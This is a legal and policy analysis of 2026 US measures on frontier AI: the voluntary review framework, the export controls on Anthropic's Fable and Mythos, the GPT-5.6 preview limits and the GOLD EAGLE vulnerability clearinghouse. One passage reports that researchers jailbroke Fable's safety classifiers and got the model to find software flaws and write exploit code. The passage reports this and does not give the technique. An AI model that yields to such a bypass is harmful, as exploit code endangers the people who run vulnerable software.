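The reply is that the disclaimer should be read literally. *Trump Drew the Right Map* regards clause (c) as the most important in the order because it rules out an FDA for AI. An official who tried to stop a launch could not cite section 3 as authority, and a developer that skipped the review would break no rule in the order. The article treats this as a shortcoming, arguing that a voluntary system can't bind a lab that is reckless or no longer wants to cooperate.

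That complaint seems to conflict with Conner's, since one critic thinks the order binds nobody and the other thinks it binds every company that matters. Both could be right about different companies. An American developer with closed models, government contracts and foreign customers has a great deal to lose by refusing, while a Chinese lab that publishes its weights has almost nothing to lose. A source familiar with the discussions told Axios that the framework depends on companies wanting to be in the government's "good graces", and that China doesn't care about that.

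The disclaimer is also narrower than it looks, because it limits only what officials can derive from "this section". Section 5 expressly preserves the authority that other laws give agencies, including the Commerce Department's power over exports. So even a disclaimer written in good faith may not protect a developer that refuses a review.

Altman's "of course" could support either side. It might mean that refusing was unthinkable after what happened to Anthropic, but OpenAI also had its own reasons to cooperate. It was planning to lobby for mandatory evaluations in June, according to an executive quoted by Just Security. A company that wants mandatory testing is unlikely to refuse voluntary testing.

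The best evidence would be a developer that released an obviously covered model without a review and suffered no consequences. Since participation is confidential, outsiders might not notice such a release. Based on public information, "licensing" seems too strong a word for the order itself but fairly accurate for the position of Anthropic and OpenAI in June. It is unclear whether the word describes the reviews since August. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) made a similar point more cautiously in *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access*, where they expected that the voluntary framework could become a foundation for more substantial oversight.

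### Who could sue

A court can rule on whether the framework is legal only if the person suing has standing, which means a concrete injury that the defendant caused and that the court could remedy.

Most suits against federal agencies also rely on the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, which lets courts set aside unlawful agency action, but generally only when the action is final. Under the Supreme Court's 1997 decision in *Bennett v. Spear*, an action is final if the agency has finished deciding and the action determines someone's rights or obligations or has other legal consequences. The President isn't an agency under the Act, so a suit would have to target the framework and the agencies behind it.

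The framework may well pass the first half of that test. Officials called it complete, though the government could argue that it is an evolving document, which is one of the defences offered for keeping it private. The second half is much harder to pass because a voluntary framework imposes no obligations. A finding that a particular model is "covered" would look more final if officials later used it to impose compulsory measures such as export controls.

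A plaintiff could try to avoid the Act by arguing that officials acted without any legal power, as the steel companies did in 1952. The Supreme Court has kept that option very narrow where the Act or another statute already provides for review, most recently in a 2025 case about storing nuclear waste. Section 5 of the order disclaims any enforceable rights, but this is a limited obstacle because the plaintiff would rely on the Constitution or a statute, and an executive order can't repeal either.

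A developer that took part has the easiest injury to prove, since a month of lost sales is worth a lot of money. But courts tend to treat a loss that someone accepted voluntarily as self-inflicted, so the developer would have to show that the government coerced it. In 2024, the Supreme Court unanimously let the National Rifle Association proceed with a coercion claim against a New York official accused of pressuring insurers to drop the group. That was a free speech case, though, and courts haven't settled how far an AI model counts as speech. Few developers would want to sue anyway, because they depend so much on the government.

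A developer that refused to take part would have no injury at first. If the government retaliated, the developer would do better to challenge the retaliation than the framework.

The most interesting plaintiff would be a firm that had not entered into any agreement. Suppose a company called Birch sells security software to hospitals. On 15 February 2027, its main rival gets access to Alder's model as a trusted partner. Birch then loses a large contract because the rival's product finds more vulnerabilities.

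Birch has a real injury, but it would struggle to prove who caused it. Alder may have preferred the rival for its own commercial reasons. In *Murthy v. Missouri*, also from 2024, two states and five social media users complained that officials had pressured platforms into removing posts. The Supreme Court held that they lacked standing, largely because the platforms had their own reasons to remove posts and the plaintiffs couldn't link particular removals to particular officials. Birch would face the same difficulty, and it would have to begin its case without seeing the framework or the list of partners.

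Even with standing, Birch would need to show that the government had violated a legal standard. The Administrative Procedure Act doesn't let courts review decisions that the law leaves entirely to an agency's discretion. The government could argue that its choice of partners is such a decision because no law sets criteria for it, which is the same gap that critics complain about. Birch could respond that if no law mentions choosing partners, no law allows the government to do it. That is probably the better argument if the government does have a veto.

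The maker of an open model would have an even longer chain of causes to prove, because its loss depends on what customers think government review means. It could also complain that the agencies never asked for public comments on the framework. Agencies must normally do that for binding rules but not for general statements of policy, so calling the framework "voluntary" would help the government here as well. Under FOIA, if an agency should have published a general policy and didn't, it can't use the policy against anyone who didn't know its terms. The government maintains that an exemption covers the document, in which case this protection wouldn't apply.

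Ordinary citizens who only want the government to obey the law don't have standing to sue. They do have standing when an agency refuses their request for records, because the refusal is itself the injury. *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026) describes a suit that the non-profit Protect Democracy has brought on this basis, asking a court to enforce a request for information about the framework.

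## The export-control order against Anthropic and the limits on GPT-5.6

In June 2026, before the framework existed, the US government restricted the newest models of two American developers. The Commerce Department issued a legal order to Anthropic, while the White House only made a request to OpenAI. By 26 June both companies were supplying their strongest models only to organisations that officials had approved.

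### From launch to shutdown

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. They share an underlying model. Fable was for the general public and had strong safeguards, including classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that detect and block dangerous requests. Mythos had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a few partners for cyber defence.

Researchers at Amazon then found a way to bypass, or "jailbreak", some of Fable's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. *The whirlwind 24 hours that led to export controls on Anthropic* (Cai and Haslett, Politico, 2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, raised the problem with the White House on 11 June.

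Senior officials met the next morning, a Friday, and then held three calls with Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick all took part. Amodei argued that the bypass was narrow and didn't carry the risk of a general jailbreak. The officials, who had checked Amazon's findings with the NSA, didn't accept his argument and urged Anthropic to withdraw Fable voluntarily.

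At 5:21 p.m. Anthropic received a letter from Lutnick requiring it to get a licence before any foreign national, including its own employees, could use either model, inside or outside the United States. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the letter gave no specific details of the security concern. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone that evening.

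The two sides disagree about whether there was ever a real request. The Atlantic Council, a foreign-policy research organisation, quotes a senior White House official who told Politico that the controls were a last resort "after begging them for hours to work with us". According to CEPA, a transatlantic policy research organisation, Anthropic says officials gave it a 90-minute ultimatum and no technical details, and never genuinely asked it to cooperate. The Atlantic Council instead describes the 90 minutes as the reported time for complying with the order. There were three calls before the letter, so officials clearly asked for something. But Anthropic says they offered only verbal evidence, and an afternoon is very little time to decide whether to withdraw a product on that basis.

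A senior official also blamed the controls on Anthropic's reaction to the concerns, Lawrence (2026) reported in *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*. David Sacks, the White House's former AI adviser, said that the jailbreak enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon" and that Anthropic had refused to fix it or withdraw the model.

Anthropic later tested other models on the tasks in Amazon's report. Several less capable models found the same vulnerabilities, and every model tested, including Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit code. This evidence comes from Anthropic itself, but more than 100 cybersecurity leaders made the same point in an open letter. The evidence is hard to reconcile with Sacks's description, unless officials had seen something they haven't disclosed.

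### What Anthropic agreed to

On 26 June Lutnick sent a second letter, which exempted certain trusted partners from the licence requirement for Mythos. The exemption also covered the partners' foreign employees and Anthropic's own. *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo*, a news article, reported that the partners were roughly 100 companies and federal agencies. Fable stayed offline. Lutnick lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access the next day.

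According to the Atlantic Council, Lutnick wrote in the letter lifting the controls that Anthropic had agreed to look proactively for security risks, coordinate with the government on future models and report malicious activity. Anthropic would also keep Mythos within approved US organisations. The company published its own, longer list of commitments:

- It will give government testers expanded early access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, along with their safeguards. Its technical staff will work beside the testers.
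- It will tell officials quickly about significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse, and show them its threat reports before publication.
- It will set up teams for joint research with the government and provide a significant amount of computing power.
- It will work towards a shared, voluntary security standard for the industry.

Anthropic said some of this was existing work, so the list doesn't measure what the government gained from the shutdown. The company also trained a new classifier that blocks Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases but flags more harmless requests.

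None of the published commitments would stop a foreign national from using Fable. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) noted that it was unclear what Anthropic had changed to prevent access by foreign nationals, and the model became available again worldwide. The government seems to have been concerned about the safeguards from the start, and export law was a quick way to get the model offline.

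The settlement also changed the legal basis of the limits on Mythos. Until 30 June, Anthropic needed a licence to supply the model to foreigners. Afterwards, it restricted the model because it had agreed to. The agreement was formally voluntary, but Anthropic had just lost its two best products for 19 days and was in a poor position to bargain.

### The law behind the letter

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department decide which commercial goods, software and technology need a licence before they go abroad. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes and enforces the rules, called the Export Administration Regulations. Most controls are in public regulations, but BIS can also send a company an "is informed" letter, telling it privately that it needs a licence for a particular kind of export. The requirement takes effect at once, without public consultation.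 Wilfully ignoring it is a crime, for which individuals can go to prison for up to 20 years.

Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains that Commerce has sent these letters fairly regularly to stop exports of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, and that broader public restrictions often follow. But Commerce had never used one so broadly.

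Bloomberg published the Anthropic letter on 16 June. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a law firm's briefing, identifies the two provisions that Commerce cited:

- **50 U.S.C. 4817(b)(1)** is part of the 2018 Act. It authorises interim controls on emerging or foundational technologies that are essential to national security.
- **15 C.F.R. 744.22(b)** is one of BIS's regulations. BIS can use it to require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an export will reach a military intelligence service, or support its work, in certain countries. They include China and Russia.

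The letter also covered foreigners inside the United States, under a rule on "deemed exports". Under this rule, a company that releases controlled technology or source code to a foreign person in the United States is treated as exporting it to that person's home country. Citizens and lawful permanent residents don't count as foreign persons. If Alder, the fictional developer, shows a controlled chip design to a Canadian engineer who works in San Francisco on a temporary visa, it has legally exported the design to Canada.

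### Why the authority is plausible

In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, the law professor Rozenshtein (2026) found the legal framework at least plausible on its face, unlike the Pentagon's earlier attempt to label Anthropic a supply chain risk. Congress wrote section 4817 for technologies too new to be on the ordinary control lists, and the section specifically allows interim controls imposed by informing a person that they need a licence. A model that can find and exploit unknown vulnerabilities would be useful to a foreign intelligence service, and Mayer Brown accepted that the reported capabilities gave this concern a factual basis.

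The United States has also controlled the export of encryption software for decades. Stan (2026), in *Emil Michael says export controls can keep AI labs in line*, reports that Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, pointed to this precedent when defending the use of export controls on AI companies.

How far the authority goes depends on what counts as the export. Rozenshtein thinks the model's weights fit best, because anyone who has them can run a copy. But Anthropic's customers never receive the weights, so controlling the export of weights would mostly affect foreign employees, possibly including people needed to fix the safeguards.

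Some of a model's answers might also be exports. The regulations define technology as information necessary for developing or using controlled items, which include some hacking tools. On this theory, Anthropic would need a licence to send working exploit code to a customer in China, but not to help the same customer with an essay. The government could justify blocking every foreign user only if Anthropic's filters were too weak to separate controlled answers from harmless ones, and the two sides disagreed about whether they were.

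### Where the fit is poor

Commerce went further and treated any use of the models by a foreigner as an export, which is the hardest position to defend. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that a deemed export requires a "release" of technology, whereas a Fable user gets replies to prompts without seeing the weights or source code. BIS explained in a 2016 rule that potential access to technology is not a release, and it took a similar view of software that customers use remotely in advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that members thought BIS lacked this power.

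Commerce could respond by pointing to distillation, in which a lab asks a model many questions and trains its own model on the answers. Anthropic itself has accused foreign labs of doing this. The Harvard Law Review essay disputes this argument because the deemed export rule excludes object code, the form of a program that a computer runs, even though engineers can reconstruct source code from it with a lot of work.

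Section 744.22 is an odd basis for a worldwide ban because it concerns military intelligence in particular countries, yet the letter applied equally to a lawyer in Toronto. Commerce didn't explain which military intelligence uses it had in mind. The government could argue that any foreign account might be a front for a hostile intelligence service, but that would better justify strict customer checks than locking out Anthropic's own British engineers.

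Section 4817 presents a procedural problem because it covers technologies that the government has identified through an interagency process, which must include a period for public comment. S&P Global (2026) reported that Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, told a House committee in July that the Anthropic letter had not gone through interagency review and didn't need to. Kessler may be right about "is informed" letters in general, but that doesn't settle whether anybody had already identified the technology through the required process. Commerce did ask for public comments in 2018 on whether AI was an emerging technology, but relying on that would be a stretch because the question was about an entire field.

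Anthropic might also have relied on an exception for published software. The Harvard essay describes this argument as plausible because Fable was widely available. It seems one of the weaker objections, though, because customers could use Fable but couldn't obtain a copy, and Mythos had never been available to the public.

Commerce published neither the letter nor its reasons. Asked about Jassy, Kessler said that the decision rested on "our evaluation of the risks" and not on a phone call. He also said that CAISI is responsible for the assessment work. Transformer had already judged that CAISI's tests made little difference to the decision. Keeping the reasons private prevents outsiders from checking whether the facts met the legal test, but it doesn't make an "is informed" letter unlawful.

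People also suspected that the government held a grudge against Anthropic. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the controls on the company, and Rozenshtein mentioned reports that the government had no plans to impose similar ones on models with comparable abilities. The limits on GPT-5.6 two weeks later weaken this suspicion somewhat.

The R Street Institute said the letter amounted to the preclearance regime that the June order had disclaimed. This fails as a legal argument because the disclaimer doesn't limit export law, but the letter is politically inconsistent with the order.

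Commerce could probably have defended an order limited to the weights or to users in the listed countries. Its ban on all foreign access looks more likely than not to have exceeded the regulations as BIS had previously read them.

### Legion LegalTech's suit

On 23 June one customer, Legion LegalTech, sued the government in federal court in Washington and asked the judge to vacate the order. Legion is an American company whose software drafts and manages legal cases. According to TechRadar's *'Way out of line'*, it employed developers in Canada and lost access to Fable when the restrictions took effect. Legion argued in its complaint that no existing control category covers access to a cloud-hosted model. It also argued that Fable and its outputs are "informational materials", which Congress has protected from restriction under the President's emergency economic powers. The second argument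 was less useful because Commerce hadn't relied on those powers.

Legion was in a better position to sue than Birch, the fictional security firm that lost a contract to a trusted partner. MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026) quotes Legion's claim to a contractual right to use Fable, and nobody could seriously say that Anthropic had cut Legion off for commercial reasons. The bigger obstacle was the 2018 Act, which exempts most BIS decisions from the Administrative Procedure Act, including its provisions on judicial review. Legion would have had to rely mainly on the Constitution, or on the very narrow argument that officials had acted wholly outside their powers.

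The court never ruled on any of this, because Legion dropped the suit after Anthropic restored access. In Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, one of the firm's lawyers said the case had been about whether an agency can shut off commercial AI "without warning, without evidence, and without process". If Legion had continued, the government would have argued that there was nothing left to decide. Courts make an exception for disputes that end too quickly to litigate, and 19 days is quick, but the plaintiff must also show a reasonable expectation of facing the same treatment again.

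### How OpenAI came to limit GPT-5.6

OpenAI had been showing GPT-5.6 to officials for about a month before its launch. Two White House offices, ONCD and the Office of Science and Technology Policy, then asked the company to release the model first to a small group of customers. Axios described this as the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before release. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, discussed the model with Lutnick on 24 June. An unnamed source said Lutnick wanted to be sure all the relevant parts of government had tested and approved it.

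The source attributed the request to the model's "Mythos-like" capability and denied that the administration was becoming more heavy-handed in general. The government published no order, letter or list of conditions. The public record of the request is mostly OpenAI's announcement, *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), in which the company said it didn't want this kind of process to become the "long-term default".

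The preview started on 26 June with around 20 companies, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). OpenAI said it shared names and the government gave feedback (Roytburg and Nolan, *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model*, 2026). Altman had told staff more bluntly, in a memo reported by The Decoder, that the government would approve access "on a customer by customer basis". This supports the view that officials could veto partners, rather than simply receiving a list.

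The general release followed on 9 July. *Altman says OpenAI made ‘many changes’ during talks with U.S* (Smillie, 2026) reported that Altman described a "collaborative back and forth" with Lutnick, Bessent and others. Altman didn't say what the changes were. He approved of government testing as long as the process was "understandable, fair and quick".

Three of the officials who had called Amodei were therefore involved again: Lutnick and Bessent personally, and Cairncross through his office. OpenAI had less protection than Anthropic in one respect. Anthropic knew which provisions Commerce was relying on and could in principle apply for a licence, while OpenAI had no licence to apply for and no formal decision to challenge.

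### When a request becomes coercion

US courts have rules for deciding when official pressure becomes unlawful coercion, although they developed them in cases about speech. In *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963), a Rhode Island commission sent book distributors lists of publications it considered unsuitable for young people. The commission could not ban books or prosecute anyone, but in its notices it thanked distributors in advance for their cooperation and reminded them that it could recommend prosecution. Police officers later visited distributors to ask what they had done. One distributor stopped selling the listed books. The publishers sued, and the Supreme Court held that the distributor's compliance was not voluntary and that the scheme was unconstitutional.

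*National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024) concerned Maria Vullo, who regulated insurers in New York. The association alleged that, in a private meeting after a school shooting, Vullo offered to go easy on the insurance market Lloyd's over unrelated violations if it stopped doing business with gun groups. The Supreme Court unanimously held that these allegations, if true, described a violation of the First Amendment. The justices considered four factors that lower courts use, none of which is decisive alone:

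1. The official's choice of words and tone.
2. Whether the official has regulatory authority over the target.
3. Whether the target perceived a threat.
4. Whether the official referred to adverse consequences.

Most accounts say the approach to OpenAI was politely worded. The headline of Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI's ChatGPT-5.6 gets the same banhammer treatment as Anthropic’s Mythos* is an exception, citing a source who said that Washington had cautioned the company against releasing the model without approval. Neither White House office regulates AI companies, but Lutnick's department controls exports, and he had used that power against a competitor only 12 days before he spoke to Altman, so he could have made himself understood without being explicit.

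It's harder to tell whether OpenAI perceived a threat. The company disliked the limits but accepted them as "the strongest path to broader availability", which sounds as if it expected refusal to go badly. However, it called its participation voluntary, and there are no public reports that anyone mentioned a penalty. A judge might let a coercion claim go forward on these facts, as in *Vullo*, but winning it would probably require OpenAI to testify that it had felt threatened.

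Officials have since tied export controls much more explicitly to refusal of the nominally voluntary review. At the July hearing, a congressman asked Kessler, the head of BIS, how the government could get the next lab to come forward. Kessler replied that BIS had "tools at our disposal" for restricting a model's spread, and that developers now knew it could use them on anyone who bypassed the June order's review process.

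Michael made a similar point in an October interview first reported in The Information's *Pentagon’s Emil Michael Vows Export Controls if AI Labs Don’t Cooperate*. Michael is a vice chair of the President's AI task force and handles its relations with the labs. When asked, he agreed that export controls were an appropriate way to keep companies in line. As proof that the government would act, he said it had imposed the controls on Anthropic within two hours of the company's refusal to pull the model. The Cato Institute thought his warning could be read as jawboning. Michael doesn't run BIS and was answering an interviewer's question, so Kessler's statement is the stronger evidence. Neither statement can have influenced OpenAI in June, but Kessler spoke before the framework's date of 31 July, so developers have had his warning for as long as the framework has existed.

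IBTimes UK's *Trump Recounts Asking an AI Executive if He Liked Orange* describes a television interview in which President Trump said that officials had told an executive at a big AI company to prepare for jail, after which the executive "totally changed everything". Trump gave no name, date or evidence. If it happened as he told it, the threat was more explicit than anything in *Bantam Books*.

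### Why the doctrine may not fit

Both Supreme Court cases involved officials who wanted to suppress speech or punish a viewpoint. The officials who approached OpenAI were apparently worried that its model could break into computers, and they would have had the same worry whatever its political opinions. In 2000, a federal appeals court held in an export-control case that encryption source code is protected speech. That ruling helps a developer who wants to publish code, but it less clearly helps one who sells access to a running model. The government can also restrict protected speech if its security interest is strong enough.

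Anthropic might have had a better First Amendment claim than OpenAI, even though it received a formal order. In February, Trump had told agencies to stop using Anthropic's models after the company refused to loosen contract terms against domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. If Anthropic could show that the June controls were punishment for that refusal, its case would closely resemble *Vullo*. Hegseth's celebration is some evidence of hostility, though the letter came from Lutnick.

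Officials may also warn people about lawful enforcement. The Court in *Bantam Books* left room for private consultation that genuinely aims to help someone comply with the law before a prosecution, and the White House could describe its calls to Amodei that way. Telling a developer beforehand that Commerce may bar foreigners from a dangerous model could be a courtesy if Commerce has that power, but if it doesn't, officials are threatening to use a power they don't have. It is therefore hard to say whether a developer consented freely without first deciding whether the June order was lawful, a question Legion's suit left unanswered.

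A court would also have trouble examining the facts. In *Vullo* the alleged bargain concerned insurance violations, which a judge can understand and a witness can discuss in public. Here the government would say the danger is classified, and judges usually defer to the executive on whether a foreign threat is serious. They would be less likely to defer on what "export" means, which is a question of law.

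Michael said on 4 November that the task force would list "in the next week or two" all the laws and regulations that apply to American AI labs, according to The Straits Times' *US Pentagon chief tech officer says government will detail laws*. If the list explained when export controls apply to a hosted model, a developer could better judge whether officials could carry out the threat.

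## The GOLD EAGLE clearinghouse and its borrowed statute

The officials who restricted Mythos and GPT-5.6 worried that attackers would use the models to break into computers. Defenders can use the same ability to find and fix flaws in their own software first. Section 2(d) of Executive Order 14409 directed the Treasury to form a clearinghouse for this work, and the government announced it as GOLD EAGLE on 14 July 2026.

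GOLD EAGLE handles the flaws that AI models find in other software and doesn't review the models themselves. But companies take part by choice and no statute creates it, so it raises much the same legal questions as the review programmes. It also depends on a temporary law that has already lapsed twice.

### How a flaw moves through the clearinghouse

AI has made it much easier to find flaws, but people still have to check and fix them. At a July forum held by the CVE Program (2026), which keeps the public catalogue of known software flaws, participants described heavier workloads at every stage. The clearinghouse tries to reduce this work, in roughly these steps:

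1. Companies and agencies scan software with AI models. The clearinghouse coordinates them so that two teams don't waste money searching the same code. A senior official said the models would include Anthropic's Mythos, according to The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities*.
2. GOLD EAGLE's own platform takes in the reports, removes duplicates and checks that the flaws are real.
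3. Engineers from government and industry decide which flaws to fix first.
4. The platform sends selected reports to an older one called VINCE, where coordinators work with the software's maker on a fix. A centre at Carnegie Mellon University runs VINCE and has coordinated this kind of disclosure since 1988, as K&L Gates' *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* (2026) explains.
5. The fix goes out to the people who run the software. CISA, the civilian cybersecurity agency, normally gives them time to install it before publishing the flaw. If the maker doesn't respond, the agency may publish after 45 days even without a fix, under CISA's *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program*.

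The last two steps existed before the June order. Experts interviewed by Cybersecurity Dive in August mostly liked the idea of telling water companies or hospitals which fixes matter most, but were much more doubtful about coordinating the scanning. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security firm Luta Security, said such coordination "only works on the people inside the tent", because researchers around the world will keep scanning whatever they want.

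### Who takes part, who pays and on what terms

In its launch statement, the White House (2026) credited "open-source software partners" and critical infrastructure companies without naming any. According to SC Media, Anthropic had committed to take part, presumably to help repair its relations with the government. The rest of the participant list is not public.

The terms for taking part are almost as unclear. At the end of July, the law firm K&L Gates found no guidance on how companies could join or what would protect the information they submitted. CISA issued guidance in August, but it seems to have mainly covered where to send reports. In September, *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Wiley Rein, still advised companies to work out with their lawyers which protections would apply.

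A company that reports a serious flaw might also worry that the NSA will keep it secret and use it for spying. The government has a formal process for deciding whether to keep flaws secret, but according to CISA's programme page, flaws reported through its disclosure programme are exempt from that process. It is less clear whether the exemption covers a report that GOLD EAGLE receives but never sends to VINCE.

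The White House said GOLD EAGLE uses the government's existing resources, and the Treasury did not specifically request money for it. Moussouris doubted that the Carnegie Mellon centre had enough analysts for a programme of this size, and without more funding some reports could wait weeks or months for review. Meanwhile, a large collection of unfixed flaws would be an obvious target for hackers.

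### Doubts about the Treasury's role

The White House also said GOLD EAGLE uses "existing authorities", but didn't name them. The clearest ones are in CISA's statute, which lets the agency receive information about security flaws that affect critical infrastructure and lets the Secretary of Homeland Security set policies for coordinating their disclosure.

The Treasury has no comparable mission outside the financial sector. Moussouris thought it also lacked the trust that researchers and software makers have built with CISA and Carnegie Mellon over decades. Alex Stamos, chief security officer at the AI coding security firm Corridor, argued that Congress had given this job to CISA and that the government should restaff that agency instead. Involving the Treasury makes practical sense because large banks were among the first companies to use Mythos, but that hardly justifies having it lead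 work on hospitals and water systems.

The President can legally choose which department chairs the work, but an executive order can't give the Treasury powers that Congress gave to Homeland Security. This limit matters little if CISA handles the reports and the Treasury mostly organises meetings.

Carnegie Mellon's role raises a less obvious problem, because the institute that runs VINCE is a federally funded research centre sponsored by the Pentagon. K&L Gates notes that such a centre may work for other agencies only under limited authorities, and only if the private sector can't do the work. Stamos thinks the private sector is already doing it well. The Linux Foundation and the security firm Chainguard have both started similar programmes, backed by large technology companies. The Treasury could reply that no company can combine industry's reports with the government's intelligence on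 hackers. CISA also already sponsors VINCE, so some of the work could continue under that arrangement.

### What the 2015 act gives companies

A senior official quoted by The Record said that the 2015 information-sharing act makes GOLD EAGLE possible, and that without it the effort would be "fundamentally challenged". The act protects companies that share information about cyber threats with the government or each other, but it doesn't create or fund a clearinghouse.

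Before Congress passed it, companies had several reasons to keep quiet. Congressional Research Service's *Cybersecurity and Information Sharing* listed fears that the public could request the information, that a company could lose intellectual property rights in it, and that a regulator could use it against the company. The act deals with these fears, and with the fear of lawsuits, through the following protections:

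- **Liability.** A court must promptly dismiss a lawsuit against a private company for sharing or receiving threat information in line with the act, under U.S. Code's *Protection from liability* (2024).
- **Antitrust.** Competitors may exchange threat information and help each other deal with a threat. They still can't fix prices or divide up customers.
- **Disclosure.** Information shared with the government under the act is exempt from FOIA and similar state laws. The government has also used the act to withhold records in the lawsuit over the framework.
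- **Regulation and legal privilege.** Regulators generally can't use the information to take action against a company's lawful activities, and sharing it doesn't waive lawyer-client privilege.

To qualify for these protections, the company must share the information for a cybersecurity purpose, first remove personal information that it knows is unrelated to the threat, and use the right channel when it reports to the government.

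The act also leaves companies free not to share information. The U.S. Code specifies that the act gives agencies no power to demand information or to make a grant or contract conditional on receiving it.

### Whether the act is still in force

The act was in force in early December 2026, but only until 11 December. Congress originally gave it ten years and has since extended it three times. *Congress Extends Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 through September 2026* (Hunton, 2026) covers the first two extensions, and *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law* (DiMolfetta, 2026) covers the third.

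| Expiry date | Law that set it | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| 30 September 2025 | The original act | Lapse of about six weeks |
| 30 January 2026 | Temporary extension in late 2025 | Lapse of a few days |
| 30 September 2026 | Spending law signed on 3 February 2026 | Extended before it expired |
| 11 December 2026 | Stopgap funding law signed on 2 September 2026 | Not yet extended by 1 December |

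The February law applied retroactively from the original expiry date, according to *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September* (2026). That helps companies that shared information during the gaps, but they couldn't have known at the time that Congress would do this.

Government funding runs out on the same day as the act, so GOLD EAGLE could lose its legal protections and its money together. International Business Times UK's *Congress Faces Dec 11 Shutdown Deadline* reported on 1 December that lawmakers had no funding agreement. Another stopgap seems likely, and CBS News' *Congress returns with short timeline to avoid government shutdown* reports that the White House has suggested one lasting until 31 March. But a stopgap doesn't extend the act unless Congress adds an extension to it. The House's first version of the previous stopgap had no such extension, as Protect Democracy's *Memorandum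 of Points and Authorities* (2026), a brief in the lawsuit over the framework, points out.

A longer renewal has wide support. The House put a ten-year extension into its annual defence bill, and DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization* that banks, utilities and others want the protections to last until 2035. The main obstacle has been Senator Rand Paul, the Kentucky Republican who chairs the responsible committee and wants free speech changes included, according to Federal News Network's *CR extends cyber info sharing law through December* (2026). He will lose the chair in January, when Democrats take control of the Senate. By mid-November, disputes over military spending and Iran had put the defence bill in trouble, according to The Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026).

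### The same report before and after a lapse

Suppose on 7 December 2026 an AI agent run by Alder, the fictional developer, finds a flaw in software that a company called Cedar sells to water utilities. The flaw could let an attacker switch off pumps. The agent found it in a licensed copy on Alder's own computers. Alder reports the flaw to GOLD EAGLE through a channel that satisfies the act, then discusses it with two rival developers whose models might find it too.

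Cedar loses a customer over the flaw and sues Alder for passing on confidential information. The court must promptly dismiss a claim about the sharing. Cedar might still claim that Alder broke Cedar's software licence by taking the program apart, since the act leaves existing contracts in place. Alder's conversations with its rivals don't violate antitrust law if they are only about the flaw and how to deal with it. If a journalist asks for Alder's report under FOIA, the government must withhold it.

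Suppose instead that Congress lets the act expire on 11 December and Alder finds the flaw on 14 December. Alder may still report it, because the act only encouraged sharing that was often already legal. But if Cedar sues, Alder has to rely on ordinary defences, and although it might well win, it would first have to pay lawyers for a year or more.

The government could still try to withhold the report under FOIA's general exemptions, but it would have to show that one applies. Alder's conversations with its rivals would probably still be legal. The federal antitrust agencies said in 2014 that properly designed sharing of threat information was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns, though that statement doesn't stop a private company from suing.

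A report Alder made on 7 December would stay protected after the lapse, because the act still covers information companies shared while it was in force.

Alder could also look for protection elsewhere. K&L Gates suggests a separate federal programme for critical infrastructure information, which offers protections against FOIA requests and regulatory use. Wiley Rein suggests putting protections into the contract terms for joining GOLD EAGLE. That could limit what the government does with the report, but Cedar wouldn't be a party to the contract and could still sue.

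Evidence from 2025 suggests that a short lapse would do limited damage. According to Computer Weekly's *US punts renewal of threat data sharing law to September* (2026), the autumn gap had little real effect on sharing. The official who called GOLD EAGLE "fundamentally challenged" without the act was asking Congress to renew it, and so may have exaggerated. Still, a company deciding whether to join a new programme with unclear terms may be more cautious than one that has shared threat data for years.

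Legal protection isn't enough to make companies share threat data. The federal government's automated system for exchanging it had 87 non-federal participants, down from 252 in 2020, according to a passage quoted by Global Finance. Most or all of that decline happened while the act was in force.

### Whether a law from 2015 covers AI agents

Protect Democracy's brief notes that the act doesn't specifically address AI, and that commentators consider its application to AI-assisted sharing an open question. But the act's wording is fairly helpful to companies. Congress included "a security vulnerability" in its definition of a threat indicator and didn't require that a human find it (U.S. Code, 2017). If Alder's agent finds a flaw, Alder is still the company that shares it. Congress also anticipated sharing between machines, and the act lets companies use software to remove personal information.

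The reporting channel is a bigger problem than the involvement of AI. The act, as the U.S. Congress passed it, protects a company that reports to the government from lawsuits only if the company shares the information in the prescribed manner. For electronic reports, this generally means a process run by Homeland Security. The Treasury is one of seven "appropriate Federal entities" named in the act, but it doesn't run that process. K&L Gates warns companies not to assume that a report sent through a university's platform meets this requirement.

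CISA is part of Homeland Security and helps run GOLD EAGLE, so it could solve much of this by making the platform an official channel under the act. The act also lets the President designate another department to run a second process after giving Congress 30 days' notice. The launch statement doesn't mention either step.

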